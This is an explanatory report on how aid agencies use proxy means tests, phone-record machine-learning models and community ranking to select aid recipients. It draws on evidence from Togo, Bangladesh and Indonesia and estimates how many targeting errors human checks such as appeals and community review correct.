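# Human validation and local knowledge as safeguards in AI-assisted humanitarian targeting

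## How aid agencies select recipients by model, and where people check the result

In humanitarian work, targeting means choosing which people or places receive aid when there is not enough for all. An agency may limit food rations to certain camps or to pregnant women, or it may ask a village to name its poorest families. Agencies and governments now also use statistical and machine-learning models, which estimate how poor each household is from data already on file and rank households by that estimate. These models can score millions of people quickly but rank many of them wrongly, so agencies also have people who can question or change the results. Staff review scores, neighbours rank one another, visitors inspect houses, and officers hear appeals. Few studies have directly tested how many mistakes these people find and how many they correct in humanitarian operations, and some of the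 best evidence comes from government welfare programmes.

Aid agencies have to choose recipients because they have far too little money to help everyone in need. Qazinform's *UN food agency seeks $12 billion to assist 91 million people* reports that the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, plans to assist 91 million people in 2027 for about $12 billion, while an estimated 266 million people faced acute food insecurity in 2025. Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* reports that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had raised only $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026, and that UNHCR's workforce had fallen from nearly 20,000 to just under 12,000 since 2024. The staff cuts matter here as much as the lack of money, because most checks need someone to answer a helpline, read a file or visit a house.

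UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) explains that the two agencies use "targeting" for identifying people in need and "prioritization" for choosing recipients when funding falls short. From here on, "targeting" covers both.

### What counts as an error

An exclusion error leaves out a household that meets the programme's definition of need, and an inclusion error selects one that does not. Recall is the share of needy households that a method selects, or one minus the exclusion error rate. If 100 households are needy and the method selects 47 of them, recall is 47% and the exclusion error rate is 53%. The inclusion error rate is the share of selected households that are not needy.

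Lowering either the exclusion error or the inclusion error often raises the other. *Targeting of Assistance to Meet Basic Needs*, guidance that WFP wrote with UNHCR, gives an example from a large cash programme for Syrian refugees in Turkey. In 2018 WFP analysts reviewed the programme's criteria and found that adding a household size of five or more as a criterion would cut the exclusion error from 31% to 15% but raise the inclusion error from 21% to 23%. According to the guidance, agencies usually prioritise reducing exclusion errors where lives may be at risk.

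An agency must measure need to apply any such definition, but governments in poor countries seldom observe incomes. The usual substitute is a proxy means test (PMT), a formula that predicts a household's consumption or food security from observable traits such as size, housing and assets. Analysts survey a sample of households about these traits and their consumption, then calculate a weight for each trait. They can apply the weights to every household whose traits are on file. The formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon, for instance, uses registration records. Relying on existing records saves the agency from visiting every household, as the WFP guidance points out, but it also allows the agency to exclude households that none of its staff have seen.

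Phone-based targeting follows the same procedure with records of calls, texts, top-ups and data use in place of household traits.

### From survey to payment: Novissi in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewe) in April 2020, when pandemic lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no social registry and no time to build one, so it used a voter registry, updated in late 2019, that listed each voter's occupation. It paid people who had declared informal work, mainly in the region around the capital, Lomé. This first phase reached 572,852 people, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021).

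For the second phase, the government wanted to reach the rural poor with money from GiveDirectly, a nonprofit that sends cash directly to poor people. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes how the team chose places and then people.

Togo's government used wealth estimates from satellite images to decide to work in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. Other researchers had already trained a deep-learning model on household surveys from neighbouring countries and used it to estimate relative wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo. Aiken and colleagues averaged these estimates within each canton, weighting them by population. The canton estimates correlated at 0.57 with consumption in a national field survey, where 1 would be perfect agreement, although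 the survey was too small to represent individual cantons.

Choosing people within the cantons took five steps, and these recur with small changes in most model-based programmes.

1. Survey a sample. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute telephoned subscribers who appeared to live in the eligible cantons and asked them about their households and assets. About 35% of the numbers drawn produced a complete interview, which left 8,915 usable responses. A full account of consumption covers more than 200 items and was not feasible by phone, so the team gave each respondent a PMT score instead.
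2. Train a predictor. The team matched each respondent to the mobile operators' records and condensed these into several hundred measures: the number and diversity of contacts, the cell towers used, night-time calls, mobile data, mobile money. An algorithm that adds together many small decision trees then learned which patterns went with a low PMT score. For respondents held out of the training, predictions and PMT scores correlated at 0.41. Measures of location alone reached 0.35, so much of what the model had learned was where people make their calls.
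3. Score everyone. The trained model produced an estimate for every subscriber active on the two networks between March and September 2020, about 5.8 million numbers.
4. Set a cut-off. The money sufficed for 29% of the people registering in the eligible cantons, and the programme accordingly took those with the lowest scores.
5. Notify people. The government advertised by radio, text message, field teams and community leaders. An applicant dialled a short code and entered a voter ID. Raftree, in *Data Responsibility and Digital Remote Targeting During COVID-19*, a case study for the cash-aid network CaLP, describes what happened next: the system verified the identity against the voter registry, looked up the phone number's score, and paid anyone below the cut-off at once by mobile money.

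The cut-off in the fourth step came from the budget, not from a line separating the poor from the non-poor. By their PMT scores, 76% of the people in the phone survey lived below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, so about two thirds of those outside the poorest 29% were also poor by that standard. The model was separating the very poor from the poor, and an applicant it correctly excluded might well be hungry.

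In the fifth step, registration, decision and payment took place without face-to-face contact because of the pandemic. This also meant that no official had to look at a case. GiveDirectly's first budget covered about 57,000 people, and the rural phase eventually paid about 138,500, according to the organization.

### How accurate the selection was

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone-based method with the geographic targeting the government had considered, which makes everyone in the poorest cantons or prefectures (the larger units above cantons) eligible. For both the actual rural programme and a hypothetical national one, they asked what share of the poorest 29% each method would reach.

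| Method | Recall, rural programme | Recall, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures | 39% | 45% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 63% |

In the rural programme, the exclusion error rate was 53% with phone records, compared with 61% to 67% with geographic targeting. The inclusion error rate with phone records was also 53%, because the programme selected exactly as many people as the test counted as poor.

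The article's summary reports a 4–21% cut in exclusion errors. These relative figures span both exercises, from the national simulation, where the error fell from 52% to 50% (a 4% cut), to the rural programme, where it fell from 67% to 53% (a 21% cut). For the rural programme alone, the range is about 13–21%. An earlier figure of 8–14%, which GiveDirectly published from the working paper, still circulates, but the *Nature* figures replace it.

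This was a real gain for people the government had no other quick way to find. But more than half of the poorest were still left out, and several features of the test make even the 47% hard to generalize to other settings.

One limitation is that the rural test defined the "true poor" by their score on a proxy means test (PMT), because nobody had measured their consumption. That PMT explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption in the national survey. The 47% is therefore the share of people classified as poor by the PMT whom the phone-based model also identified. The national simulation avoided this problem by using measured consumption. A PMT reached 63% of the poorest in that simulation, but the researchers caution that they had calibrated it on the same survey and that a PMT would do worse in the field. Togo could not have used a PMT in 2020 anyway, because it had no registry.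 Aiken and colleagues recommend using phone data to supplement PMTs and community-based methods, not to replace them.

Novissi paid by mobile money, so people without access to a phone could receive nothing under any method, and the researchers measured accuracy among phone users only. In the 2018–19 field survey, roughly 15% of households had no phone. The share was 23% in rural areas, where only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Ownership had probably risen by the end of 2020, and several SIM cards could be registered through one handset. But the team's finding that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men applies only to households already in the phone records. Devpolicy, a blog on development policy, made the general point in November 2026 that average accuracy can rise while a programme keeps missing the same households.

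The program also missed people before the model was applied. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 28% of those who tried failed. A successful registration took four attempts on average. These hurdles overlap with one another and with phone ownership, so multiplying their rates would overstate the total exclusion. But people who never registered had no decision to contest, and a review of scores would not have found them.

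Novissi was an early deployment, and a favourable one in one respect, because the team trained the model on a survey completed weeks before the payments began. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, lists later adaptations in Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Novissi's results do not necessarily hold elsewhere. In Bangladesh, targeting by phone records identified far fewer of the poorest than a PMT did.

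### Where the errors come from

A household can lose out wrongly for three quite different reasons, and a check that helps with one may be useless for another.

The data may be wrong or old. A refugee register may still list a breadwinner who has died, or omit a child's disability. UNHCR and WFP call it an implementation exclusion error when a household is left out because its file does not show that it meets the criteria. In Togo, when the model and phone records were about 18 months out of date, precision (the share of selected people who are truly poor) fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over geographic targeting. In principle, an error about a single household is easy to fix, because someone can supply the correct fact and the same formula will then give a different result.

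The data can also be right and the prediction poor. Two families may use their phones in the same way while one has a plot of land and the other has debts. Updating the record does not help the second family, because nothing in it is wrong. A reviewer needs evidence that the model lacks and permission to prefer it to the prediction, which is harder to organise. The UNHCR and WFP brief suggests home visits with a short questionnaire that goes beyond the programme's own criteria, but adds that the agencies' joint hub knew of no operation that had done this within a joint appeals process. The brief warns that if households could request a visit themselves, a large share of those excluded would probably do so. It proposes instead that field staff and community representatives refer cases, and that a different unit reassess them.

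Local people may also reject the definition of need itself. A model may predict consumption well in a village where people consider widows, or families without land or livestock, the most in need. The WFP guidance states that "targeting should not be solely a data driven exercise" and that agencies should interview both eligible and non-eligible households about whether the criteria seem fair.

How well a selection rule appears to work depends on whom the aid is meant to reach. The first phase of Novissi selected informal workers because they had lost work in the lockdown. Measured by poverty in the rural survey, the same rule reached only 22% of the poorest, worse than a lottery. This isn't evidence of bad data or bad prediction, since the government had set out to help a different group. Aiken and colleagues point out that a similar mismatch can arise after a flood or an earthquake, because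 the people hit hardest may not be the poorest. This makes checks by local people hard to assess. When villagers overrule a formula on these grounds, a researcher who measures consumption records a new error while the villagers see a correction, and they can both be right about what they measured.

The agencies use one term, "design exclusion errors", for households in need that do not meet the eligibility criteria, whether the cause is a poor prediction or a disputed definition.

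### The checks, and how to count what they correct

A check is any step at which a person can question or change a model's output. Six kinds recur, and they are listed here roughly in the order they happen.

- Consultation on criteria takes place before the agency fixes its rules, and asks affected people which households they consider neediest.
- Analysis of local context comes in when the agency chooses areas, as analysts compare a model's output with what they know of the place.
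- Community ranking happens during selection: neighbours meet and order the households, instead of the model or alongside it.
- Staff review falls between the score and the decision, when a caseworker sees the score and may overrule it.
- Household visits can precede or follow the decision, and confirm or correct in person what is on file.
- Appeals begin after notification, when an excluded household asks the agency to reconsider, often through what agencies call a grievance redress mechanism.

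Novissi's rural phase had some such human channels, though most did not directly affect individual decisions. Raftree reports that GiveDirectly was in touch with more than 100 community leaders and that both recipients and non-recipients could call hotlines. The hotlines let people voice concerns and informed the programme's evaluation, but they were not an appeals process that could reopen a case. The research team also planned extensive in-person surveys to document targeting errors. Aiken and colleagues later wrote that a resurgence of COVID-19 had forced them to postpone indefinitely a large in-person survey planned for early 2021.

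The presence of a check tells us little about how many errors it removes. The sections that follow therefore use a simple accounting of their own:

errors corrected = wrong exclusions × share reaching a reviewer × share recognised × share reversed

Each share applies to the cases left after the previous step. Suppose a model wrongly excludes 200 households. Half reach a reviewer, the reviewer recognises the mistake in 40% of those cases, and half of the recognised mistakes lead to a changed decision. Then 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 households get the aid they should have had, and 180 do not. The numbers are invented, but none of the three shares is especially low. Even if the reviewer recognised every mistake, only 50 households would get aid, because the losses at the other two steps would remain.

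Different factors lower each share. To reach a reviewer, people must know about the channel and be able to use it. UNHCR and WFP report that refugees in Uganda, Rwanda, Niger and Mauritania submitted appeals far more often at face-to-face desks than through helplines, which suggests that a helpline alone would miss many. Whether the reviewer recognises an error depends on what they can see and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Changing the decision then requires authority and money. The brief advises agencies to hold back a reserve for successful appellants. If the reserve runs out and no new funds arrive, an agency may have to put people on a waiting list even after agreeing that they belong in a higher category of need.

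People also overturn correct decisions, and these errors count against the ones they fix. If the review that corrected 20 wrongful exclusions also removed eight needy households from the list, it reached 12 more needy households overall. Admitting households that do not meet the definition adds inclusion errors, and under a fixed budget each of these takes a place from someone else.

Agencies seldom publish figures that fit this formula. After a 2021 targeting exercise for refugees in Rwanda, 16% of the households not ranked most vulnerable appealed and 71% of the appeals succeeded, moving 11% of these households to a higher category. In Mauritania in 2022, 41% appealed and 60% of them succeeded, moving 25%. UNHCR and WFP give these numbers to help offices plan staff and reserves. They work well for that purpose, but they do not show what share of errors was corrected, because they leave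 out how many households were wrongly classified in the first place. Of every 1,000 refugee households in Rwanda outside the top category, about 114 won an appeal. The process might have caught every error if 114 had been misclassified, but at most a little over a quarter if 400 had been. Some successful appeals may also reflect a new illness or a death in the family rather than an earlier mistake. To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure need independently, both among households that appealed and among those that did not.

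## Community ranking against phone data and surveys in Bangladesh

A study of a cash programme in southern Bangladesh provides the independent measure of need that appeal statistics lack. Researchers recorded the consumption of some 5,000 households, whether or not any method had selected them, so they could compare how many poor households a community meeting and a model each identified. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) believe their paper, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, is the first to directly compare phone-based targeting, community-based targeting and a PMT. Two of the five authors, Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, also worked on the Togo study.

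GiveDirectly ran the programme with Bangladesh's government in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, a district that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees. The researchers report that it paid 30,000 taka, about $300, to each of 22,000 households, but GiveDirectly reports a payment of 15,000 taka. The programme targeted the poorest 21% of households, a share set by the budget. A phone-based model chose the recipients, and the community meetings decided only who received a separate payment of 1,100 taka, about $9.

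### How the researchers compared the methods

In February and March 2023, the team listed 106,000 households in 201 villages and recorded their phone numbers. In March it interviewed a random sample of 5,006 households across 180 neighbourhoods about their spending, assets and family members. Consumption per person in this survey is the benchmark for all the results below. A household counts as poor if it is in the poorest 21%, which meant living on less than about $4 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. This cutoff is a little above the upper poverty line for rural Bangladesh, so some of these households would not be poor by the national definition.

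The PMT drew on 45 traits from the same interviews, such as roof material, livestock and the age of the household head. The team fitted it on three quarters of the sample, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Aiken and colleagues regard the result as a best case, because a real programme would drop questions that applicants could easily answer falsely, and its data would usually be older.

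For the phone model, all four mobile operators supplied records from March to July 2023 for households that had consented. The team condensed these into 1,578 measures and trained a model to predict consumption from them. No single measure predicted consumption well. The strongest, the average phone credit top-up, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption. The model could not score 6% of households because they had given no number, had refused consent or did not appear in the records. The comparison ranks these households last.

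The meetings followed the procedure that BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organisation, uses for its own programmes.

1. Field staff split any neighbourhood of more than 100 households into segments of 50 to 100.
2. With the help of senior residents, they invited 12 to 25 people, making sure that women, students, farmers, labourers and businessmen took part.
3. The participants drew a map of the neighbourhood and identified every household by name and occupation.
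4. They wrote each household on a card and hung the cards on a string in order of socio-economic status.
5. The poorest 20% on the string received the 1,100 taka. Participants knew this from the start.

The researchers also tried using neighbours' knowledge without a meeting. During the March survey, they privately asked each respondent to place their own household and eight randomly chosen nearby households on a five-step scale, from a family that "has the most" to one that "has the least". No money depended on the answers. Averaging them gives every household a private peer rating.

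### How many of the poor each method found

The table shows recall when each method selects 21% of households. The rank correlation compares a method's ordering of all households with their ordering by consumption, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the last column, the target is the poorest 21% of households within each neighbourhood, not across the whole area.

| Method | Recall | Rank correlation | Recall within neighbourhoods |
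|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 0.65 | 43% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% | 0.51 | 37% |
| Phone records | 32% | 0.23 | 28% |
| Private peer ratings, own rating included | 31% | 0.32 | 29% |
| Private peer ratings, neighbours only | 28% | 0.23 | not reported |
| Community meetings | 26% | 0.15 | 26% |
| Random choice | 21% | 0.00 | 21% |

The PMT found twice as many poor households as the meetings, which did only five percentage points better than a lottery. The phone model found 32% of poor households and the PMT found 52%, which contradicts the claim in GiveDirectly's summary that the phone model "matched survey-based methods". GiveDirectly acknowledges further down the same page that the PMT was more accurate.

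Targeting was hard for every method because Cox's Bazar is a small area where most households live on similar amounts, and accuracy falls when there is less difference to detect. Aiken and colleagues compared their figures with earlier evaluations, mostly from Africa, and found that both the PMT and the meetings came close to the accuracy expected at a 21% quota.

The phone model's six-point lead over the meetings depends partly on differences between neighbourhoods. Each meeting could rank only the households in its own neighbourhood, so to compare methods across the whole area, the researchers had to assume that the poorest fifth of each neighbourhood was equally poor. The phone model could also pick up differences between neighbourhoods. When the test removes those differences, the phone model's lead shrinks to two points, which is about how much results vary between random splits of the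 sample. The PMT keeps a large lead in both tests.

The meetings were also at a disadvantage because they took place in November 2023, eight months after the consumption survey. A family that lost its main earner in the summer would be poor in November but not in the March data, so a meeting that correctly identified it as poor would be marked wrong. The PMT used traits recorded in the same interview as the consumption data, and the phone records began in the same month. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a PMT loses about nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age. No comparable figure exists for the meetings, but the delay could account for some of the gap.

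The households that the meetings wrongly left out also tended to be poorer than those the other methods missed. Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues note in their slides, also titled *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, that the meetings were, if anything, slightly more likely to miss the extreme poor. An agency therefore can't assume that neighbours will at least identify the poorest households.

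### What neighbours know, and what a meeting does with it

The private ratings did better than the meetings, although they took people no more than a few minutes and nobody had any money at stake. One explanation is that public discussion loses information, because people may defer to a senior resident or avoid calling a neighbour poor to their face. But part of the advantage comes from each household's rating of itself, without which recall falls from 31% to 28%. Self-ratings alone reached a rank correlation of 0.40, far above the meetings, but an agency could hardly rely on them once people knew that a low rating brought cash.

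The question format made a surprising difference. Respondents also ranked their eight neighbours from worst off to best off, and a list based only on these rankings found 22% of the poor, practically the same as chance. The five-step scale found 28%, with the same people judging the same neighbours.

Many respondents in these neighbourhoods, which were larger than small hamlets, did not know the households they were asked about. They could skip any family they did not know, and the typical household was rated by four of the eight neighbours asked. A meeting pools what its members know, but 12 to 25 people ranking up to 100 households will still be guessing about some of them.

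### Widows: private knowledge or another idea of need?

Among households with the same consumption and otherwise similar traits, those headed by a widow or widower were more likely to be selected by meetings and private ratings, but not by the phone model or the PMT. This result is statistically fragile. The estimate for meetings is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.056, which only just passes the usual significance threshold, and it comes from a table of 80 such estimates, about four of which would pass by chance. However, the preference appears in both community methods, and researchers in Indonesia have found it too.

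An earlier version of the paper, *Poverty Targeting at Scale* (2025), offers the interpretation that neighbours may know of hardships that neither a survey nor a phone record captures. For example, a widow may have debts, or sons who send no money home. If so, a community meeting could correct a model's errors even by the agency's own definition of need.

The November version adds that communities may care about something other than consumption. Participants were asked about socio-economic status, and they may feel that a widow deserves help even if she consumes as much as her neighbours.

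The evidence weakly suggests that neighbours had a different idea of need rather than better information. The PMT included marital status among its 45 traits but still did not favour widows, which suggests that marital status added little to the prediction of consumption. The phone model and the PMT favoured households that spend a large share of their budget on food, a common sign that a family is close to subsistence, but the meetings did not. If neighbours had better information about who was struggling to eat, they would probably have favoured these households too.

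The PMT strongly favoured large households, but the meetings did not. The PMT did so because the study's poverty measure divides a household's total consumption by the number of people in it, counting an infant as a full adult. When the researchers gave children less weight, recall rose from 26% to 28% for the meetings and fell from 52% to 50% for the PMT. So a small part of the meetings' apparent error came from how the researchers had defined poverty.

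But a different idea of need does not explain all of the disagreement either. The survey asked families how well off they considered themselves compared with others in the village. The meetings' ranking correlated at 0.20 with these answers, hardly better than the 0.15 for consumption and no better than the phone model's 0.23, so it was not closely tied to how poor people felt. The private ratings reached 0.63, but this figure is inflated because they include the household's own answer to nearly the same question. Limited knowledge probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. To separate it from a difference in values, the researchers would have needed to record why each meeting placed a household where it did.

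The meetings did not systematically leave out ethnic minorities or socially isolated households, despite common worries that community selection does. The phone model favoured isolated households, perhaps because people with few contacts call fewer numbers.

### What accuracy costs

Because money spent on choosing recipients cannot go to them, Aiken and colleagues asked which method does the most good with a fixed budget. They used the Bangladesh programme's budget of $5 million and its 100,000 households to screen.

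They assumed that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer household. In their formula, a household with consumption *c* has welfare *c*^(1−σ)/(1−σ), where σ governs how quickly the value of extra money declines as consumption rises. They set σ at 3, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much as another. For each method, they added up all households' welfare after the transfers, subtracted the total without any programme, and divided the result by the gain from perfect, costless targeting.

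| Method | Fixed cost | Cost per household screened | Total screening cost | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | $52,900 | $1.25 | $177,900 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | $46,600 | about zero | $46,600 | 45.1% |
| Community meetings | $19,300 | $2.33 | about $252,000 | 38.8% |

A random draw would have achieved 32.6%. The PMT's higher cost reduced each transfer only from $236 to $229, which is small given how many more of the poor it found. The meetings cost more per household than the PMT interviews and found half as many of the poor. This order of costs is unusual, because interviews were exceptionally cheap in Bangladesh. In published research, the median cost per household is $4.00 for a PMT and $2.20 for community meetings.

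Phone data are a better way to target aid than a proxy means test (PMT) when the budget is small relative to the number of households to be screened. With a budget of $4 per household, PMT interviews at $1.25 each would use almost a third of the money, while the phone model costs about the same whether it scores a thousand households or a million. In Bangladesh, the phone model did better when the budget was below $4 per household screened, or below $15 if a PMT cost the more typical $4.00. With data from Togo, where phone records predicted poverty better, these thresholds rose to $31 and $51. GiveDirectly's programme had about $50 per household, so the PMT was clearly better. A typical cash programme run by Bangladesh's government has between $0.73 and $7.59 per household, because it must consider 41 million households.

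The team then applied the two higher thresholds, $15 and $51, to the social assistance budgets of 95 countries. Under both thresholds, the PMT was the better choice in 66 countries and phone data in ten. In the other 19, the better choice depended on whether the figures came from Bangladesh or Togo.

These sums leave out some costs of both the phone-based method and the in-person ones. The researchers assigned no cost to developing the algorithm, and the operators took part without charge. GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) puts the setup time for a phone-based system at 6 to 18 months, compared with 4 to 6 months for the organisation's usual in-person programmes. The sums also exclude the time people spend answering questions or sitting in meetings. Valuing that time at local earnings would add about 9% to the cost of a PMT and,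 for the households that attend, 94% to the cost of the meetings.

Community meetings would have to be far more accurate to become the best choice. In a simulation with a $4.00 proxy means test (PMT), they performed best for budgets of $10 to $30 per household once their rank correlation with consumption reached 0.50, compared with the actual 0.15.

### Why residents preferred the meetings anyway

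In October 2024 the researchers returned to ask 1,100 households about both selection processes. Of these, 58% were satisfied with the meetings and 32% with the phone-based selection; 79% thought the meetings were fair, and 45% thought the phone-based selection was.

These answers are hard to interpret. The phone-based transfers were worth over thirty times as much as the payments that followed the meetings, so missing out on them hurt more. The transfers had also arrived nine months before people gave their answers, and the later payments only two months before. Nobody had been randomly assigned to one process or the other, and recipients of each payment tended to prefer the process that had selected them.

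When asked how the phone programme had decided who was eligible, people repeatedly replied that they had no idea, and one said that nobody had told them. Several described the community meetings correctly, although one person thought they were a lottery and another complained that most of the rich had received aid. The researchers had explained almost nothing about the phone model, and an excluded family that does not know the basis for a decision can hardly point out a mistake in it. GiveDirectly has since tried out explanations in Malawi, and reports that people were much more likely to be able to describe the method in their own words after hearing a four-paragraph script with pictures and everyday scenarios.

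### Adding the neighbours' names to the phone model's list

The study compares communities and the model as alternatives. Each ranked every household from scratch, and the meetings did not review the model's list. An agency that already uses phone data will want to know how many of the model's mistakes neighbours would correct if it asked them too. The study did not test this, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

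If 210 of 1,000 households are poor and the phone model selects 210 households, it would include 67 of the poor ones (32%) and miss 143, whose places would go to households that are not poor. If residents at a community meeting name 210 households, they would include 55 of the poor ones (26%) and 155 of those that are not poor (about 20%).

Now suppose the agency keeps the phone model's list and adds everyone the meeting names. Suppose also that the model and the meeting make their errors independently, so the meeting is equally likely to name a poor household whether or not the model listed it, and the same is true for non-poor households.

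| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the phone model | 67 | 143 | 210 |
| Added by the meeting | 37 | 127 | 164 |
| Still left out | 106 | 520 | 626 |

The meeting adds 164 households, of which 37 (23%) are poor. Drawing 164 households at random from those the model left out would add about 30 poor households (18%), so the mapping, discussion and card sorting find about seven more than random selection would.

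This test is generous to the community check because it assumes that every wrong exclusion reaches a reviewer and every recognised error leads to a changed decision. The accounting introduced earlier then gives 143 × 1 × 0.26 × 1 = 37 wrong exclusions corrected. Weak recognition alone leaves about three quarters of the errors in place. The exclusion error rate falls from 68% to 50%, but the agency must pay 374 households instead of 210, an increase of 78%. A PMT would have reached 109 poor households with the original 210 places, slightly more than the 104 that the model and the meeting reach together.

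Using the meeting as a veto would be worse. If the agency paid only the households on the phone list that the meeting had also chosen, it would drop 164 households, about 50 of them poor.

Most agencies cannot add places and would have to swap households. Aiken and colleagues simulated this with the real rankings, so their result does not depend on the independence assumption. They removed the least poor household on the phone list, added the poorest one that only the meeting had named, and repeated the exchange. Accuracy did not improve, though the earlier version of the paper had reported a gain of half a percentage point. Giving the meetings' rankings to the machine-learning model as an extra input worked slightly better, raising recall from 32% to 34%, or about four more poor households in every 1,000. Swapping in names from the private peer ratings gained a few points.

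A community meeting that sees the model's list might be more or less accurate than these figures suggest. Its members would not need to rank 100 households, most of whom they barely know. They could concentrate on who was obviously missing, including families without phones, whom the programme had excluded automatically. But they might also defer to the model out of automation bias, or argue harder for relatives when $300 is at stake instead of $9. No such meeting took place in Cox's Bazar. Agents on the national helpline called the selected households, confirmed their identities and collected some further information, but these calls could not identify households left off the list. GiveDirectly now proposes that field teams follow up on a phone-based list to "verify or expand the pool", but its account of the Bangladesh programme includes no trial of that step.

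## Village selection in Indonesia and Niger, and its combination with formulas

In the winter of 2008–09, Indonesia's government ran a trial that combined community ranking with a formula, in the opposite order from the one GiveDirectly proposes. In some places, residents ranked their households and a PMT then checked the poorest. Other places used only the ranking or only the PMT, so researchers could test whether the combination worked better than either method alone. A later experiment in Niger involved much larger payments and produced different results on which method people trusted. Both took place in government welfare programmes, not humanitarian operations, although the Niger experiment also tested a formula close to those that humanitarian agencies use in the Sahel.

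### The Indonesian experiment

Indonesia's national cash programme paid about $10 a month to some 19 million households during economic crises in 2005 and 2008. Enumerators asked neighbourhood leaders for a list of candidates and then scored the listed households with a PMT. The World Bank estimated that 47% of the poor received nothing in 2005–06 and that 45% of the money went to people who were not poor. Protests followed, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues then worked with the national statistics bureau to design an experiment that examined both the accuracy and the public acceptance of targeting (*Targeting the Poor*, 2012).

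The researchers selected 640 subvillages, neighbourhoods of 54 households on average, in three provinces. About 30% of households would receive a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, roughly $3 or a little more than a day's wage. They randomly assigned each subvillage to one of three methods.

- In 209 subvillages, enumerators visited every household and recorded 49 indicators, such as wall type, motorbikes and schooling. A PMT with separate weights for each district turned these into a score, and the lowest scores qualified.
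- In 214 subvillages, residents ranked everyone at a meeting. They first discussed what distinguishes poor households from better-off ones. A facilitator then had them order name cards on a string, as in Bangladesh, drawing the cards at random and comparing two households at a time. This took about an hour and 40 minutes. Residents knew that the government would fix the number of recipients and leave the ranking alone, but they did not know the number.
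- In 217 subvillages, residents held the same meeting, but the facilitator announced that enumerators would check the lowest-ranked households. The enumerators visited one and a half times as many households as there were payments, and the PMT chose among those.

A survey firm had measured consumption in about nine households per subvillage before anyone mentioned the programme. The selection followed 44 days later on average, much sooner than the eight-month gap that complicates the comparison in Bangladesh. A household counted as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

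### Similar errors, far fewer complaints

The table's figures for community ranking and the hybrid are the PMT's average plus each method's estimated difference from it. The third row differs from the inclusion error rate used earlier because it is a share of non-poor households, not of recipients.

| | PMT | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
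| Poor households left out (exclusion error) | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Non-poor households selected | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poorest half of the poor left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per subvillage | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the subvillage head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Subvillage heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Residents who would add a poor household to the list | 57% | 38% | 59% |
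| Cost per subvillage, with residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The PMT made slightly fewer errors overall, but the three-point difference is barely significant even by a lenient statistical test. Nearly all of the difference comes from households close to the poverty line, especially those just above it that were selected at the meetings. The three methods excluded almost the same share of the poor. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a monthly payment of 100,000 rupiah, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the PMT and to 32.0% with either of the other methods, a difference that could be due to chance.

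The design limited the PMT by giving each subvillage a fixed number of places, so the PMT could not move money from a richer subvillage to a poorer one, although its scores would have allowed this. Without this restriction, its lead over the meetings would have been about six points. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues for the research funder 3ie, describes a later trial in 600 Indonesian villages, where community selection was also less accurate than a PMT. Self-targeting, in which people apply and the government then verifies their claims, reached poorer recipients than the PMT did and cost less to administer.

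Complaints differed much more than errors between the two methods. Residents put about a third as many complaints in the box after a community ranking as after a PMT, although the ranking had left out just as many of the poor. An agency that used complaints to estimate errors would have wrongly concluded that the community meetings had removed most of them. Appeals can mislead in the same way, since people may contest a list because they distrust its origin, or accept one that has wronged them.

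It isn't clear what produced the goodwill. Taking part can't have been the main reason, because satisfaction was just as high where only a few local leaders had attended. The goodwill also didn't depend on how closely the community's list matched the one a PMT would have produced. Alatas and colleagues conclude that people valued knowing a local process had taken place, but residents also wanted fewer changes to the names on the list, which suggests the list mattered too. The subvillage heads' approval is weaker evidence, because they had helped to organise the meetings.

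### Why the hybrid failed

The hybrid cost more than either method alone, and it was no more accurate than the meetings and much less popular. Alatas and colleagues had added the PMT check mainly to stop local leaders from favouring their relatives, but they found no such favouritism.

The order of the steps also limited which errors the check could correct. In a subvillage of 54 households with 16 payments, enumerators would visit the 24 lowest-ranked. The PMT could replace some of the 16 poorest in the meeting's ranking with households from the next eight, so a wrong prediction could cause a family that the meeting had placed correctly to lose its payment. The other 30 households had no chance of a payment because nobody collected their data, even if the meeting had badly misjudged how poor they were.

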